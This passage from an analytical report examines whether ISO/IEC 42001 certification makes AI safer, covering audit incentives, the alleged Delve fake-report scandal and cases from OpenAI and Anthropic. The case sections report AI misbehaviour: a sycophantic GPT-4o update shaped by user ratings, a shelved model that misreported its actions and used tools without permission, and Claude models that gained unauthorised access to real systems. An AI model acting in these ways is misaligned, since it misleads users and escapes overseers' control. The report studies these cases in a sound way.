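According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified organisation can be a single department. But ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. This should prevent a company from excluding the team that tests a certified chatbot, but it probably would not prevent the company from leaving out a different and more dangerous product.

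A buyer can ask the certifier whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. The audit report goes to the audited company, and the certifier must normally keep its contents confidential. If auditors see signs of an immediate and significant safety risk, they must tell the company and, if possible, the certifier. This rule does not mention warning the public.

Outsiders therefore can't easily tell a rigorous company from one that barely passed. A certifier can even grant a certificate while minor nonconformities remain, provided it has accepted the company's plan to correct them.

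### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, an American startup that sells AI tools for compliance work, of producing fake evidence for its customers. The post, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the audit firms merely approved the reports. The accusations concern ISO 27001, the information-security management standard, and SOC 2, a type of report in which accountants assess how a company protects data.

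According to Sacra's investor research, *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, 493 nearly identical SOC 2 reports were allegedly involved. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve promised to get companies through certification in days instead of weeks or months, and it told Inc. in January that it had more than 1,000 customers.

These are allegations from an anonymous source, and they don't concern ISO/IEC 42001. If they are true, many of Delve's customers may not have known that their reports were worthless. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications could still be liable.

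The case is relevant to AI because Sacra expects ISO/IEC 42001 to become the equivalent of SOC 2 for AI companies. If it does, companies will want certification quickly and cheaply to win contracts, as they already do with security reports. Confidential audit reports would also make copying harder to notice, because a buyer usually sees only one report and can't tell that it is almost the same as hundreds of others.

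### How to repair audits

Defenders of certification can reply that these findings show a problem with how companies buy audits, not with management-system standards. The Gujarat experiment strongly supports that reply, since auditors became far more honest once their incentives changed.

Similar changes are possible for AI. An accreditation body or a regulator could randomly assign each company a certifier with the right expertise, collect the fees and pay every certifier a flat rate. A second team could then re-check a sample of audits without warning. If re-checks raised the chance of discovery from 1 to 20 per cent for the certifier with a client worth 60,000 in fees, the expected cost of leniency would rise from 30,000 to 600,000, far more than the fees.

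For an AI product, the second team could repeat some of the company's tests on the version that customers use. This would catch invented results and a switch like PIP's, but not a weak test, because a chatbot that passed 50 easy messages would probably pass them again.

Paying auditors for accuracy is harder, because there is no correct measurement of a risk assessment's quality to check them against. One way around this comes from a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. With a company's consent, an accreditation body could similarly plant a serious fault in the company's files, such as a missing test for a known hazard, and see whether the auditors found it.

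Forged certificates have a simpler remedy. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral recommend that certifiers let anyone verify a certificate online, and that a single international database list all valid certificates, as one already does for the aerospace industry. The international database would expose counterfeits and unaccredited certifiers, but a company that doesn't use its management system would still be listed as properly certified.

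Reformed audits would cost more. Gujarat's flat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying. Companies would also have to be compelled in some way to use the reformed audits, since a company that dislikes its assigned auditor could otherwise go to an unaccredited certifier or do without a certificate. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, about 28 per cent of the plants in the study submitted none in the first year, though some of those had closed or disputed that they were eligible.

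Honest audits led to cleaner plants in Gujarat because the reports went to a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding a legal limit. An equally honest ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would report to the company being audited, using criteria the company wrote. Better audits could greatly reduce superficial compliance, but a company could still choose lenient criteria and meet them.

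## Case evidence from AI companies

AI companies have held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates since at least January 2025. Researchers could in principle check whether certified developers release safer products, but no public dataset links certificates to product incidents. The available evidence consists of a small number of certificates, each covering particular products, and a few episodes that companies or outside evaluators have described in detail.

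### Certified developers and the scope of their certificates

Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025 and called itself one of the first frontier AI companies to have one. Schellman, the audit firm that also described StackAware's risk assessment, issued the certificate under ANAB accreditation. The announcement refers to "our AI management system" but doesn't list the products, teams or models it covers. According to the announcement, the certificate is available through the company's online trust centre.

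A support article from Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface that other companies use to build on its models. A separate article covers the free version and personal subscriptions, so a parent can't infer from the commercial list that the management system covers the version on their child's phone. The list also doesn't show whether the certificate covers models that only Anthropic's own staff use. The public registry entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), gives a date and a general description of the standard, but not the certificate's scope or any information about how the products perform.

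Other developers name the products whose management systems are certified. IBM has a certificate for the management system behind its Granite language models. Salesforce has one for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, and for Einstein and Slack AI. Oracle has one, also from Schellman, for cloud and software services.

Microsoft's certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes models from OpenAI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. A customer can therefore use an OpenAI model through a certified service, even though OpenAI trained it under its own processes.

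Whether OpenAI has a certificate of its own is less clear. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a page updated in July, lists security and privacy audits for its enterprise products but not ISO/IEC 42001. The text of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO certificates, none of them for ISO/IEC 42001. But StackPosture, an anonymous online tracker, recorded an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in June 2026, citing the same portal. OpenAI's own pages are better evidence than the tracker, but they don't rule out a certificate that the company hasn't listed there.

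### The missing data on certificates and incidents

Roberts and Ziosi point out that there are no public datasets on who is adopting which standards. Researchers who don't know which companies use a standard can't compare those companies' incidents with those of other companies.

Research on AI accountability has a similar gap. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models and compared their proposals with ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's framework. It found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring their effects. Technical researchers measured faults such as false statements and bias, but governance researchers did not measure whether oversight or redress worked. A study of certification would have to measure both. The review did not search specifically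 for studies linking certificates to incidents, so it can't establish that none exist.

StackPosture lists certificates and incidents on the same page, but it tracks only security incidents. In June 2026 it listed none for OpenAI, more than a year after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users.

A useful dataset would need the dates and scope of each certificate, the incidents involving the products it covers, and the number of people using those products. Without user numbers, a popular chatbot would look more dangerous than an obscure one simply because more people could report problems.

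### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, the company explained how this had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

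Before the release, automated tests measured the model's personality and its skills in areas such as mathematics and coding. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experts inside the company talked to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the update with those of people using the existing version.

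The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. But no release test measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and released the update. It later described this as "the wrong call".

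The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on it.

After the release, OpenAI monitored use of the update and decided within two days that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. OpenAI's process therefore failed to prevent the release, but it led to a quick withdrawal and new safeguards.

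OpenAI's account doesn't mention ISO/IEC 42001 or any other general standard. No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a test for sycophancy by name. Following it might still have helped, because OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no release test of whether the model followed that rule. An internal auditor who compared the Model Spec with the list of tests could have noticed the gap. The standard also requires a new risk assessment when a company proposes a significant change, but OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle and might have decided the requirement didn't apply. Once the testers raised their doubts, the standard would have left the decision to managers.

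The episode challenges the view that competent people who follow a serious process will reach the right measures. OpenAI had expert staff, ample resources, several kinds of test and the power to stop the release. Its account gives no sign that it was applying ISO/IEC 42001, so defenders of the standard can fairly say that this was not a failure of the standard. They would find it harder to argue that OpenAI's process lacked rigour. They could point to the missing test, but people recognised only afterwards that it was decisive.

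OpenAI could correct the mistake so quickly partly because the previous version still worked and the fault was easy to see. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault that developed over months, or affected only a few people, might have lasted much longer. OpenAI had an interest in showing that it had learned from the mistake, and its account gives no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

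### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's tests stopped a release. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to introduce the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex.

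Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision. She said the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even if using them might be unsafe.

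This is the clearest case here of a process producing a specific safety result. OpenAI's tests found two named faults, and the company compared the results with a required standard and called off a launch that was only weeks away.

The GPT-4o episode may also have influenced the decision. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had used its tests for deception mainly to track progress, not to block launches directly, and promised to change this. Sixteen months later, it gave deception as one of two reasons for cancelling a launch. The correction step of a management system is supposed to produce this kind of learning from failure, but the order of events doesn't prove that the 2025 change led to the 2026 decision.

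OpenAI's compliance pages don't list a general AI standard for this period either, but the company had a comparable process. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework that matches its safety practices to duties under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, according to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Publishes Governance Framework as AI Regulation Bites*. OpenAI therefore had legal reasons to follow an orderly process, apart from any benefit of the process itself.

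ISO/IEC 42001 would have supported the decision but would not have been enough to produce it. Its controls require a company to meet "appropriate requirements" before deployment, so an auditor could have objected if OpenAI had set requirements and then released a model that failed them. But OpenAI would have written those requirements itself, and the standard's guidance would have let it reconsider them when the model fell short.

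Commercial interest could explain much of the outcome. Customers who use an AI agent for their work need to know what it did, and they will blame the developer if it lies to them or uses a tool without permission. In the earlier cost-benefit example's terms, OpenAI would bear a fairly large share of the harm. Zeff also links the decision to a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving across the industry, and notes that OpenAI expected its future models to be even more capable. A developer probably loses less by skipping one model when a better one is on the way. Readers would need the test scores and thresholds to tell whether OpenAI's bar was strict or the model was unusually bad.

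### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's case differs because the company held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout. In August 2026 it published its *Risk Report*, which sets out its arguments about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. One section covers misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a kind of filter. The gap affected the company's rating for chemical and biological risks, according to the post. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to verify that its controls work. If the certified management system covered this filter, the required checks apparently missed the fault for a long time.

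METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the non-public version also suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

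This distinction matters because limited capabilities may not last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A company whose main protection is its models' limited capabilities has to repeat its assessment with every substantial improvement.

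The October review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

The review judged an argument, so its direct result was a better-informed public, not a new safeguard or a cancelled release. An earlier review seems to have affected Anthropic's own text. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. When METR (2026) published that review with an updated one, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

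Working with METR also led Anthropic to discover a safety incident. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were later assembling material to share with METR when they found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

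Anthropic responded by searching roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude examined the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This search resembles the ISO/IEC 42001 requirement that a company check for similar problems elsewhere after a nonconformity. But the standard would not have required Anthropic to give transcripts to an outside evaluator, which is how the missing incident was discovered.

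### Employee-like access for METR

Anthropic announced much broader access for METR's staff five days before METR published its October review, but the reviewers had done their work without that access. Six METR staff can now use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

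METR had far less information when it evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 shortly before. In its September summary, METR (2026) lists scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview with an Anthropic employee and ten business days of access to the model for its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

A review under the new arrangement was soon more critical on one point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

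Outsiders still can't check all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, and in the November assessment of research speed it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and state its main conclusions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

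ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require this access or a published outside review, so Anthropic's certificate doesn't explain either, although a company used to documenting its risks may find it easier to share the documents with outsiders. Anthropic's own safety policy, which its risk reports discuss at length, is a more direct explanation. METR wasn't paid for its September evaluation, so it lacked the financial incentive that can make commercial auditors lenient, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

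### Why these cases cannot establish cause

The three cases involve two companies, which differ in staff, products, customers and internal policies as well as in whether they advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done with a certificate in April 2025, or what Anthropic would have done without one in 2026.

Small numbers would be a problem even if the companies were otherwise identical. Suppose that 20 per cent of releases by uncertified companies lead to a serious incident, and that certification halves this to 10 per cent. The chance that three releases in a row go well is

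0.8³ ≈ 51 per cent without certification

0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent with it

Three good releases would therefore be only weak evidence that a company benefited from its certificate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 200 releases from each group. They would also have to treat every release as independent, even though updates to the same model are not.

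The cases are also skewed toward events that drew public attention. The GPT-4o update was too visible to ignore, and shelving a finished model made headlines. If a company quietly fixed a fault before launch, or released a model whose harm nobody noticed, the public would probably never hear about it.

The GPT-4o episode shows that a company with experts and several layers of tests can miss a foreseeable fault. If OpenAI has no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the Astra decision shows that a company can stop an unsafe release without one. Neither case can be used to estimate how common such failures and decisions are.

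Comparing the companies' incident counts would also be misleading, because the counts depend on how thoroughly each company searches, and a developer that never searched would have reported none. Anthropic found its fourth incident by reviewing its transcripts again for METR.
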